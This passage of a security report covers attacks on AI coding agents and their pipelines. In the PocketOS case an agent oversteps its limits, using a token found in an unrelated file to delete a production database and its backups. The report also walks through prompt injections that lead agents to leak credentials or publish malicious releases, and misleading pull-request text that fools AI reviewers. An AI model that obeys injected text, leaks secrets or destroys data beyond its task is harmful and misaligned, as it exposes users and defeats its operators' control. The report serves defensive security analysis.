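The argument is weaker for the many dependencies that developers use only to build or test software. These never reach a customer's machine, but they can put code into the product through the agent. Removing a compromised dependency also doesn't remove code the agent has already written. A malicious build tool could add lasting code to the product by editing files itself, but an agent can fit the change to the surrounding code.

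An attack through the agent can therefore continue after the dependency is removed, and it is also easier to hide. That would justify a simple precaution, such as alerting the developer when an instruction file appears during a task, even if OpenAI is right that the attacker gains no new means of access.

### Whether AI reviewers catch the code

Two 2026 studies reach seemingly opposite conclusions about how easily misleading text can fool an AI reviewer. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, found large effects from the description of a pull request. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found almost none from comments in the code. The designs were quite different:

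| | Melo and colleagues | Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Changes to real projects that undo a security fix | Samples of typically 15 to 60 lines with one flaw each |
| Misleading text | Pull request description, in 15 styles | Code comments, such as a false record of a security audit |
| Reviewer's task | Approve or reject, with no mention of security | Find vulnerabilities |
| Choice of cases | 1,062 of 2,250 requests, each approved by at least one of two weaker reviewers | All 100 samples, each detectable by conventional scanning tools |
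| Result reported | Share of requests rejected | Change in the share of flaws found |

Thornton tested eight models. The five commercial ones found 89% to 96% of the flaws in code without comments. Adding misleading comments raised or lowered each model's detection rate by at most about 5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6's rate, for example, fell from 95% to 94%. More elaborate deceptions were no more effective, but Thornton tried them on only 30 samples, which turned out to be easier than average.

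In Melo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the requests under every style of description. The other five reviewers did much worse, with rejection rates falling below 35% when the description claimed that someone had already approved the change or that another package required it. Claims the reviewer could check against the change itself, such as a promise of new tests, lowered rejection rates less.

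The clearest evidence that wording matters is that GLM-5 gave different verdicts on identical code when the description changed. Of the changes it approved because the description claimed an earlier approval, it rejected over 80% when they came with another description. GLM-5 could evidently detect the problem in most of these changes but accepted the claim as a reason to approve them.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because the studies differed in their tasks and code. Thornton asked directly for vulnerabilities, so a comment had to hide a flaw that the model was already looking for. Melo and colleagues asked for a decision on a change, and a plausible reason for the change counts in favour of approval. They also used real projects, where an excuse is harder to refute because a check that the attacker calls redundant might really exist in another file.

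The choice of cases widens the gap further. Melo and colleagues discarded every request that two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had both rejected, so their figures overstate how often an average malicious request would get through. This especially affects the results for those two models, which were also among the eight reviewers tested. Thornton's short samples probably bias the results in the opposite direction. The strongest models did fairly well in both studies.

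Success also depends on whether the attacker can practise. Both studies used fixed texts, whereas *ALIBI* (2026) adapts its comments to the target. It evaded all four vulnerability detectors it was tried on by citing outside guarantees that they couldn't verify. Some of Thornton's comments made similar claims and failed, so an unverifiable claim isn't enough by itself. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that simple misleading descriptions failed against real review tools, while repeatedly refined ones succeeded in 32 of 33 cases.

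Researchers have not yet agreed on whether to hide the code author's descriptions and comments from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues restored detection in all affected cases by removing descriptions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that in *ALIBI*, separating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. In Thornton's tests, though, removing comments lowered one model's detection rate from 93% to 89%. Giving the models a conventional scanner's findings worked better, with an overall detection rate of 96.9%.

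Neither study measured how often reviewers reject sound code, and a reviewer that rejected everything would score perfectly on Melo and colleagues' main measure. Both studies tested flaws in code, not altered lock files or substituted packages, so they don't show whether an AI reviewer would have caught Trail of Bits' backdoor.

### What carries over to images

The lock file or the missing check looks the same to a reviewer whether the agent's instruction came from text or an image, so the results on finding flaws in code should carry over to image instructions. How often an image would lead an agent to write such code is mostly untested.

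Ghostcommit is the closest evidence. Agents read a procedure in an image and wrote the developer's secrets into new code, so an image can determine what an agent writes when an instruction file points to that image. An image could plausibly deliver a package name in the same way, since a name is much shorter than that procedure, but none of the studies here tested this.

The Copilot attack could also start from an image, since GitHub passes pictures in an issue to the agent and a filter for hidden characters doesn't affect them. However, the maintainer would see the picture, so the attacker would have to make the writing small or faint, and many models fail to read or follow such writing. The attack also relied on text that imitated a conversation, and nobody has shown that this works as well in an image.

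An architecture diagram would suit an attacker who wants an agent to leave out a check. A label that describes another component as validating all input looks like ordinary documentation, and the agent might omit the check without treating the label as an instruction. The memory files had only a weak effect, which is some reason to doubt that this would work often, but no one has measured it.

Images could also mislead the reviewer. A pull request can include a screenshot of a passing test report, which is easy to fake and hard to verify from the code. Melo and colleagues made such claims only in text.

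## Deployment pipelines: how an outsider's contribution reaches credentials and releases

Hostile code in a pull request usually has to get past a reviewer before it can harm a project's users, but an attacker can skip that step by targeting an agent in the pipeline. Some projects start an agent as soon as a stranger opens an issue or a pull request, on a runner that holds an access token and a key for the model. Sometimes an attacker can also reach the credentials for publishing releases. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. All the prompt injections in this section were text, mostly in the title or body of an issue.

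### One run, step by step

Suppose the online shop adds an agent that triages new issues, which means labelling them and asking for missing details. The customer's report about the grey photos then starts a sequence that Microsoft (2026) found to be much the same across vendors. Each step rests on an assumption that can fail:

| Step | What happens | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The customer opens an issue, and GitHub starts the job that responds to new issues | Anyone who can report a bug may start a job with privileges |
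| Credentials | The runner receives a repository token, a key for the model and any other secrets the workflow lists | Everything in the job can be trusted with all of its secrets |
| Prompt | The harness puts the customer's title and description in the prompt with the shop's instructions | The model will treat the customer's words only as material to examine |
| Action | The model returns tool calls, and the harness executes them | A tool call reflects what the shop wanted |
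| Output | The agent posts a comment, edits the issue or opens a pull request | Whatever the agent writes is safe to publish |

Ordinary pipelines also give secrets to jobs, but those jobs run commands that a developer chose in advance, whereas an agent chooses its commands after reading the issue. Developers already guard against a simpler attack, in which a workflow pastes a stranger's text into a command and the machine executes part of it. They usually do this by passing the text separately, as a variable. In *PromptPwnd*, Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido points out that this doesn't stop prompt injection, because the model still reads the text.

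The output step lets the attacker collect what the agent finds. On a public project, anyone can read the agent's comments and often the job's log, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive the data. Blocking the agent's access to the rest of the internet doesn't help much, because the agent still has to post on GitHub.

A screenshot in an issue can affect the agent only if the harness or one of the agent's tools downloads it, and none of the attacks below required such a download.

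### Triggers that withhold secrets and triggers that don't

A trigger is the event that starts a workflow. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. GitHub treats the resulting pull request differently depending on the trigger:

| Trigger | What starts it | Secrets when an outsider starts it |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | A new or updated pull request | Withheld by default from forks, and the repository token is read-only |
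| `pull_request_target` | The same event | Available to the workflow |
| `issues` and `issue_comment` | A new issue or comment | Available to the workflow |
| `schedule` | The clock | Available, though an outsider can't start it directly |

GitHub withholds secrets from `pull_request` workflows triggered from forks because the pull request may have changed the code the job will run. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub uses the project's own copy of the workflow, so an outsider can't edit its commands. This makes it reasonable to allow secrets in an ordinary workflow, but not in one that runs an agent, because the outsider's text can lead the agent to choose different commands.

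The safest trigger is inconvenient for agents because an agent usually needs an API key to call its model, and that key is a secret. A maintainer who wants automatic reviews of outsiders' pull requests therefore has a reason to pick the trigger that supplies secrets. Security researcher Aonan Guan, whose account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), notes that public repositories use this trigger.

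Some harnesses also check who started the job. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action run only for users with write permission, but each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. Daelman calls Anthropic's setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a workflow with that setting on could almost always obtain a privileged repository token, even when Claude fetched the attacker's text itself instead of receiving it in the prompt. Codex also restricts the agent's rights on the runner by default, so a project has to loosen two settings before it is exposed.

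Projects sometimes have good reason to change the check on who can start an agent, since a triage agent that responds only to employees can't sort bug reports from the public. But Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that in some non-default configurations, any outsider can bypass the check and start the agent. It also reports misconfigured workflows in production repositories with more than 200,000 stars combined. Stars are users' bookmarks, so the figure indicates popularity, not how many projects are at risk.

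### PromptPwnd, December 2025

PromptPwnd is Aikido's name for the combination of a stranger's text, a privileged agent and a way to publish the result. Underhill (2025) reported the finding on 4 December in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*. The main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where the agent triaged new issues.

An attacker could reach the agent through the title and body of an issue, which the workflow inserted into the prompt. The job had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token that could write to issues and pull requests. The agent was only permitted to print text and to view, edit or comment on an issue, but an agent that can edit a public issue can publish a secret in it. Daelman's test issue led the agent to replace the issue's text with two of the job's keys.

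Daelman ran the test on a private copy with test credentials and took nothing from Google. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them. It had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it flagged, and it sells a scanner for this kind of flaw, so the count deserves some caution.

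### The Cline compromise, February 2026

On 21 December 2025, less than three weeks after that warning, Cline added a triage agent to its repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent, Claude, could execute shell commands on the runner.

The job's own permissions looked modest. Its token could read the code and write to issues, but couldn't push changes. The weak point was the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that later jobs can reuse them. The triage job shared its cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attack could therefore move from one job to the other:

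1. The attacker opens an issue whose title leads the agent to install a package. Installing it runs the attacker's code on the runner.
2. The code replaces files in the shared cache with altered copies.
3. That night, the release job loads the altered files and runs them. This job holds the publishing tokens, which the attacker's code can now read.
4. The attacker uses a token to publish a release.

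The nightly tokens were as powerful as the ones for normal releases. Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that two of the marketplaces attach a token to the publisher, and that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, attaches it to the package. Cline published its nightly and normal versions under the same names, so separate tokens would have made no difference unless the names were also separate.

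Khan discovered the flaw and tried the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and published it on 9 February after getting no answer. Within 30 minutes of publication, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held valid credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0.

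The evidence that the attacker got in through the triage agent is strong but partly circumstantial. Cline explains how the flaw made the theft possible but does not identify the GitHub issue that started it. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the attack to a GitHub issue with instructions injected into its title. Khan had also noticed odd failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggests an intruder had got in before he published anything. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he did not test on Cline's own repository.

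Cline's repairs covered much more than the prompt. It removed the AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, which could be stolen. GitHub now confirms the identity of each release job as it runs. Cline also tests that old credentials no longer work, instead of relying on what a management page shows.

### How one token reached the users

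A publishing token lets its holder release software through a registry under the project's name. The attacker therefore didn't have to change Cline's source code. Cline found no unauthorised changes to it, so a developer who inspected the public repository would have seen nothing wrong.

The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script, which npm runs automatically after installation. The script installed OpenClaw. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line tool from npm without specifying an older version got the new one. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Some of those were probably automated or repeat installations, so the headline's count of machines may be too high.

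Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the impact as low, and so does Cline. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline says nobody took user data. But the same script could have run a program that stole every key on the developer's laptop.

Cline's editor extension was a larger channel than its npm package. Khan notes that the company had recently celebrated five million installations, and the extension can update automatically. The nightly release jobs also held the tokens for publishing it. Cline replaced those tokens correctly on 9 February and, after checking every release since December, found no unauthorised version.

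### Comment and Control, April 2026

Guan disclosed the next set of attacks on 15 April 2026, after working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The attacks' name plays on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hacked machines. GitHub is the channel in these attacks, because the instruction arrives in an issue or pull request and the stolen keys are sent out the same way.

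| Agent | Entry point | Permission used | Result | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Shell commands with access to the job's secrets | An Anthropic key and a repository token in a comment | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Posting comments | A Gemini key in a public comment | Accepted the report and paid a reward |
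| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue that a maintainer assigned to it | Shell commands and pushing to a branch | Four credentials in a file in the pull request | Said it was exploring tighter restrictions |

These were demonstrations, and Guan reports no victims. An outsider could use the first attack only against a project whose workflow trigger gives secrets to pull requests from forks, which normally receive none. The two attacks that began with issues don't have this limitation.

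The Copilot result is the most worrying because none of the three safeguards GitHub had added stopped the theft. One removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but other programs on the same machine still had them. A scanner looked for leaked keys by their usual pattern, but the agent had encoded them. A firewall limited outside connections, but it has to let the agent send its work to GitHub.

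Guan hid the instruction in an HTML comment, which seems to conflict with Trail of Bits' earlier finding and GitHub's statement that such comments don't reach Copilot. GitHub's filter may have changed between the tests or may not have covered every route to the agent, so maintainers shouldn't rely on it.

Guan criticised Anthropic's fix because it blocked only one command, and others could reach the same data. He recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and refusing everything else. Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action. Anthropic removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands in setups where outsiders could start the agent, but the file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could still reach the model's API key. Microsoft demonstrated the flaw in a laboratory and reported it on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

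Restricting tools one at a time is fragile because the secret stays on the runner, where an unrestricted tool may reach it. Removing the secret from the job would avoid this, but the agent would need another way to call its model.

### Novee's findings at Black Hat, August 2026

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own agent repositories, and presented the work at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, he chose these repositories so that nobody could blame the results on inexperienced developers. He started with an unprivileged account and a single GitHub issue, according to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026). This was enough to run code on the runners behind Anthropic's and Google's repositories, and to take over the next scheduled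 agent run on OpenAI's.

*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' repositories in their default configurations. This seems to conflict with the rule that Claude Code Action and Codex Action ignore users without write permission. Most likely, "default" refers to the workflows the vendors ran and offered to others, some of which have to be open to the public. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) says that other organisations could have inherited the same exposure because the vendors shipped similar configurations.

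In Claude Code, an injected issue led to code execution, which let Meged read files and take GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches before it assigned a public vulnerability number, CVE-2026-54316. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), covers only how the data got out. Claude Code's web tool had approved every page on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker could make the agent request pages in the attacker's own area there, then read the data from the site's public download counts. Neither a permission prompt nor the workflow's list of allowed tools applied to these requests. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.163.

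**Gemini CLI.** GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes two flaws of a more basic kind. In pipelines, the agent automatically trusted configuration files in the folder it was working on, so a pull request could include its own settings and use them to run code. When a workflow turned on automatic approval, the agent also ignored the finer restrictions in its list of permitted commands, so a project that had allowed one harmless command had in fact allowed every command. An outsider could exploit this second flaw directly by opening an ordinary issue.

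MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, describes the configuration-file flaw, which let code run before the sandbox started. The flaw has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, compared with 6.0 for the one in the Claude Code record. These scores apply only to the recorded flaws and don't show which agent is safer overall.

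Pillar Security also found the Gemini CLI problem, and its demonstration shows that an attacker can use a small permission to gain a much larger one. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* (2026) reports that Pillar's researchers used the first stolen credentials to start other workflows in the repository, and eventually gained permission to change Gemini CLI's source code. They demonstrated this on 20 April, and Google released patches by 24 April.

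Google's fix requires each project to declare that it trusts the folder, and the agent now enforces the full list of permitted commands. Some older pipelines stop loading their settings until someone adds the declaration. The declaration is only one line, so a hurried team could trust the folder again without first reviewing who can write to it. Projects that pinned an older version of Gemini CLI in their workflow have to update it themselves.

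OpenAI's Codex agent worked in several passes, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that the attacker's instructions persisted from one pass to the next. A scheduled run could therefore follow instructions from an outsider who had no permission to start it. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that the fix is to change the workflow and that OpenAI issued no product update. If so, projects that copied the vulnerable workflow have to find and fix it themselves.

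Meged did this research on live systems, with no reported harm to users. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of either numbered flaw, but that was six weeks before the talk publicized the details, so it is little evidence of what attackers have tried since. Isbarov and colleagues have tested the same kinds of attack more systematically, in live GitHub workflows.

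### What real attackers have tried

Cline is the clearest case in which prompt injection of a pipeline agent led to software being installed on users' machines. Microsoft has also seen attempts in public repositories. In one, someone opened an issue on a copy of a large documentation project, presenting the issue as a request for diagnostic data. The triage agent found the right page and added an invisible element that would have stolen visitors' login sessions, but it could only propose the change in a pull request. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the copy to find out which instructions worked.

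The Miasma worm, which spread much further in June 2026, is sometimes grouped with these attacks because it targeted coding agents. Tenable traces it to a Red Hat employee's stolen login, which criminals had held for seven weeks. On 1 June, the worm infected 32 official Red Hat packages with a combined 80,000 to 117,000 downloads a week and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) counted another 57 infected npm packages on 3 June. Within five days of the first infections, GitHub had disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

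The worm ran its code through settings files that it added to repositories. These files made developer tools, including Claude Code, run a program at startup. StepSecurity, which examined an infected Microsoft repository, found that copying the project to a computer was safe but opening it in one of the targeted tools was not. Because the harness started the program itself, the attack did not rely on prompt injection, and a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have stopped it. According to Dataminr (2026), a toolkit published on 9 June and presented as the worm's full code targets 15 coding agents.

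One of Cline's repairs was to publish its releases with a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of the source code and workflow run that produced them. A user who checks for one could reject a package that an attacker uploads with a stolen token, as happened with version 2.3.0. But an attacker who controls the release job can get a genuine attestation, and Tenable reports that Miasma's malicious packages had valid ones at a high level of assurance. Someone who had poisoned the cache of a nightly job that signed its releases could have done the same, so removing the cache from Cline's release jobs probably matters at least as much as the signature.

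## Infrastructure provisioning and production systems

A release job with a publishing token can put hostile code on users' machines. A job that runs Terraform holds a cloud credential, which may let it open a private network to the internet or delete a database. At the online shop, only the pipeline held that credential, but some teams let the agent run Terraform directly.

### From a declared file to a live change

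Operators specify only the final state of their infrastructure, as *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) puts it, and Terraform gets there in four stages:

1. **Declaration.** A person or an agent edits the configuration files.
2. **Recorded state.** Terraform reads its state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real resource in the cloud account. It then asks the cloud provider for that resource's current settings.
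3. **Plan.** Terraform compares the configuration with what exists and lists everything it would create, change, replace or delete.
4. **Apply.** Terraform carries out the plan by calling the provider's API under a cloud identity. This is usually a role, a named set of permissions that a job takes on temporarily.

An agent may have access to any of these stages, and each one gives an injected instruction something different to work with:

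| The agent can | What an injected instruction could achieve |
|---|---|
| Edit the configuration | An open port, a new administrator or a deletion, once someone applies the change |
| Read the state file | Theft of passwords and of a map of the infrastructure |
| Write the state file | A later plan that deletes resources still in use |
| Run a plan | Hostile code running with the planning job's credentials |
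| Apply a plan | Anything the role permits |

Terraform's planning step leaves the cloud account unchanged, but it downloads plug-ins and can run external programs to look up values. If a pipeline automatically plans every pull request, a stranger's unreviewed configuration may therefore run code in an environment that holds a cloud credential.

State files are sensitive because Terraform records the properties of each resource in them, often including database passwords in plain text. Marking a value as sensitive hides it on screen, but the file still contains it. Newer versions can keep some values out of the state, but only if the configuration uses that feature. An agent that reads the state to diagnose a failed deployment can therefore obtain passwords that nobody meant to give it.

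Write access to the state is more dangerous. When the state contains a resource that the configuration doesn't mention, Terraform treats the resource as removed from the configuration and plans to delete it. An attacker who can add an entry to the state can exploit this without changing the configuration.

Teams usually keep Terraform's state file in shared remote storage with its own access rules. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compared 2,645 pairs of agent-written and human-written pull requests for Amazon Web Services. In it, 7.7% of the agents' requests and 7.6% of the humans' introduced a configuration with no remote storage for its state. The file then stays on whichever machine runs Terraform. If that is a developer's laptop, a coding agent there can probably read it.

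The role that applies changes tends to have broad permissions because it must be able to create any resource the team might declare. Permission to manage identities is especially risky, since anyone who controls a role that can create other roles and set their permissions can often use it to give administrator rights to that role or to an outsider. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it covered. Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen role, but an attacker can delete a database within a few minutes.

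### How one line exposes a network or deletes a database

A firewall rule contains a range of permitted addresses. A range ending in /24 covers 256 addresses, perhaps those of the shop's office. A range ending in /0 covers all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet addressing system. Replacing /24 with /0 is a valid edit, and Terraform lists it in the plan as an ordinary change. An attacker would still need a password or a flaw in the database software to get the data, but the edit removes a layer of protection that the other layers may depend on.

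Deletions in Terraform can be hard to spot. Terraform changes some properties in place, but it can change others only by deleting the resource and creating a new one. Turning on encryption for an existing AWS database requires this kind of replacement, so a one-line edit that looks like a security improvement can leave an encrypted, empty database, unless deletion protection or a similar setting stops it. Renaming the entry that declares the database can also replace it with an empty one if the developer doesn't record the move.

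Terraform clearly labels these replacements in the plan, but a pull request shows only the edited line. A reviewer who approves the code without opening the plan can miss them.

### Security errors in model-written infrastructure code

In May 2026, agents wrote 8,057 of the roughly 35,400 pull requests (about 23%) in Barrak and colleagues' sample of public infrastructure projects, up from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025. The typical agent-written pull request changed 302 lines when a developer submitted the agent's work and 247 when the agent was openly credited, compared with 71 for humans. None of this research involved images or attackers.

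Barrak and colleagues used language models to label what each change did and corrected the totals with a human audit. Among requests developers submitted with an agent's help, 14.2% broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human requests and 9.5% of requests openly credited to agents. The researchers don't regard these differences as established. When agents extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their changes broadened permissions, so an injected permission would not look unusual in such a request.

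About a quarter of the agents' migrations and removals might destroy stored data. That figure is rough, because the sample used to validate the labels contained only three destructive changes.

Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured security more directly. Twelve model configurations wrote code for 100 cloud deployments, and three security scanners checked the 1,196 resulting files along with 634 files written by people. In files of similar size, the models' code had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human-written code. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, in files that declared a single resource. In files with twenty or more resources, it was 1.4 and not statistically significant.

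The ratio should be interpreted with caution. Just over half of the requests asked for something insecure, such as an open login port, so many findings show a model following instructions. Without those requests, every configuration's rate was still 2.40 to 3.87 times that of the human files. Only 15 requests left security entirely to the model, which Shaw considers too few to measure default behaviour. The human files came from public repositories of production-style and reference infrastructure, which may be tidier than the code most companies write.

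Some models write much more secure infrastructure code when the request specifies security requirements. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 AWS tasks with three levels of security detail and ran two scanners, Trivy and Checkov, on the valid results. When the request didn't mention security, Claude Opus 4 produced four files that passed Trivy and none that passed Checkov. With detailed requirements, 92.5% of its files passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. GPT-5.4 wrote valid Terraform more often than any other model, but only 16.4% of its files passed Trivy at the most detailed level.

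A failed check doesn't always give an attacker a way in. The two most frequent Checkov failures were missing event notifications and missing copies of data in another region. Most of the findings that Shaw's scanners graded were of medium severity or lower, and about 18% were high or critical.

Barrak and colleagues' matched pairs suggest a smaller difference between agents and people. Agents introduced at least one of six wasteful or poorly managed patterns in 10.4% of pull requests, and humans in 10.3%. These patterns concern cost and upkeep more than security, so the result doesn't contradict Shaw's. The setting probably matters too, because Shaw's models wrote each file from scratch in one attempt, whereas an agent in a real project has existing code to copy and a developer who may correct its work before submission.

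### From a diagram to cloud configuration

Cloud architects usually draw a system before anyone builds it, so generating the configuration from the drawing is an obvious use for a vision-language model. *Diagrams to CDK/Terraform using Claude 3 on Amazon Bedrock* (Pandharkar, 2024) showed how to do this with a model that is now several generations old. AWS has since published sample software that does the same. A user uploads a diagram, a model summarizes it, and a further workflow turns the result into code for the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which defines infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. The code includes the permissions the system will need.

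AWS advertises that this speeds up building and deployment by 80% to 90%, but it gives no accuracy figures and warns customers in a disclaimer not to use the sample in production accounts. No published study seems to have measured how often a model turns a cloud diagram into correct configuration. Two studies of related tasks give some idea of accuracy. Both used images, but neither tested attacks.

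*Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,431 questions about 154 diagrams, such as which component an arrow leads to. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 70.18% correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 56.36%. Diagrams of how components interact, which came from Microsoft's cloud documentation, were generally harder than diagrams of database tables. Newer models may well do better.

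Zilberman, Krief and colleagues (2026), in *Config But Verify! ReGeNet*, went further and had models change the configuration of network devices using a picture of the network and a written request. Their results for reading diagrams look much better. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini averaged more than 0.94 out of 1 in similarity to the correct description, even for messy hand-drawn sketches. Accuracy fell sharply beyond roughly 150 to 500 devices, depending on the model.

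The scores differ partly because one measures similarity to the correct description and the other measures exact answers. A description with one wrong connection out of thirty is still very similar to the correct one, but it gives a wrong answer to any question about that connection. Exact answers matter more for security, because a single misread line can wrongly place a database inside or outside the private network.

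Zilberman and colleagues also examined 91 results, chosen partly because they had gone wrong. The most common failure, in 34.0% of them, was an incomplete implementation. In another 18.7%, the model assumed something that the diagram or files didn't support. Adding a second agent to check the first agent's work raised quality by about one point out of 100 for the simpler model and made no significant difference for the reasoning model. Such a checker would be a weak defence against a malicious diagram, because it tests whether the configuration matches the request, and the diagram is part of the request.

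### A hypothetical diagram with an extra instruction

Suppose the online shop wants to move its customer database into a new private network. A contractor sends an architecture diagram, and a developer asks a coding agent to build what it shows. Beside the database, in the same small print as the other captions, someone has added a note that reporting partners must be able to connect from any address and that a partner's cloud account needs an administrator role.

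Tests have shown that some models struggle to read small text in images, so they may miss the note. But a diagram is useful only if the model can read its captions, so the developer has a reason to supply a large, sharp copy. The agent also has more reason to follow the note than it would if the note were in a bug report, because the developer asked it to treat the diagram as a specification.

If the model follows the note, it writes configuration for 40 resources, two of which come from the attacker: a firewall rule that admits every address and a role that an outside account can use. The consequences depend on what the agent is allowed to do next.

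| The agent may | What happens | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only propose changes | The two resources appear in a pull request and in the plan | Nothing, unless someone approves and applies them |
| Apply to a test account | Both resources exist within minutes, beside a database of invented customers | Control of the test account, and a bill for the shop |
| Apply to production | Both resources exist within minutes, beside the real database | Administrator access to the shop's cloud account |

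If the agent is only allowed to propose changes, a reviewer can ask why a partner needs to be an administrator, although a reviewer who expects 40 new resources might not notice two extra ones. Review also offers no protection if the reviewer merges without reading the plan and the pipeline applies merged changes automatically.

The test account protects the shop only if it is really separate. Teams often copy real customer records into test systems or let the two networks communicate, and either would give the attacker a way to reach real data. A successful test can also make the configuration look safe, so someone later applies the same files to production.

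In production, the role that gives an outsider administrator access is more dangerous than the firewall rule. With that role, an attacker can copy the whole database using the cloud provider's own tools, without the database password. Deleting the role and the rule afterwards removes that access but doesn't recover the data, and the attacker may already have created other roles.

### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

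In July 2025 an attacker planted a destructive prompt in the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

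AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the malicious code, which the bulletin doesn't describe, contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete local files as well as storage buckets, virtual servers and user accounts in the cloud. The prompt presented this as cleaning up the system. It was a text prompt and included no image.

The code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, and AWS says the code changed no services or customer environments. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The first version of its bulletin mentioned only an attempted modification that affected no end users, but the later version acknowledges that AWS distributed the code.

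The incident shows that an attacker can deliver an instruction through the assistant's own publisher, so a developer who opens only trusted repositories is still exposed. It doesn't show whether the model would have followed the instruction, because the prompt never ran. The damage would have varied by user, since the extension runs on the developer's machine and its commands would presumably have used whatever cloud login was there. A developer with read-only access might have lost local files, while one logged in as an administrator could have lost most of the cloud account.

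An attacker can sometimes exploit a coding tool through the files it reads, without access to a release. AWS's October bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that malicious files could inject prompts into two of the company's coding tools, which could run certain commands without asking the user. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), published in June, describes a flaw in the software behind the Amazon Q extensions. If the user agreed to trust a malicious project, the software could run commands from the project's configuration files.

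### PocketOS: a deleted database and its backups

Agents have destroyed production systems without any attacker. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, an account by PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and the infrastructure provider as Railway. A single API call deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

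The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by using a token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume that held production data.

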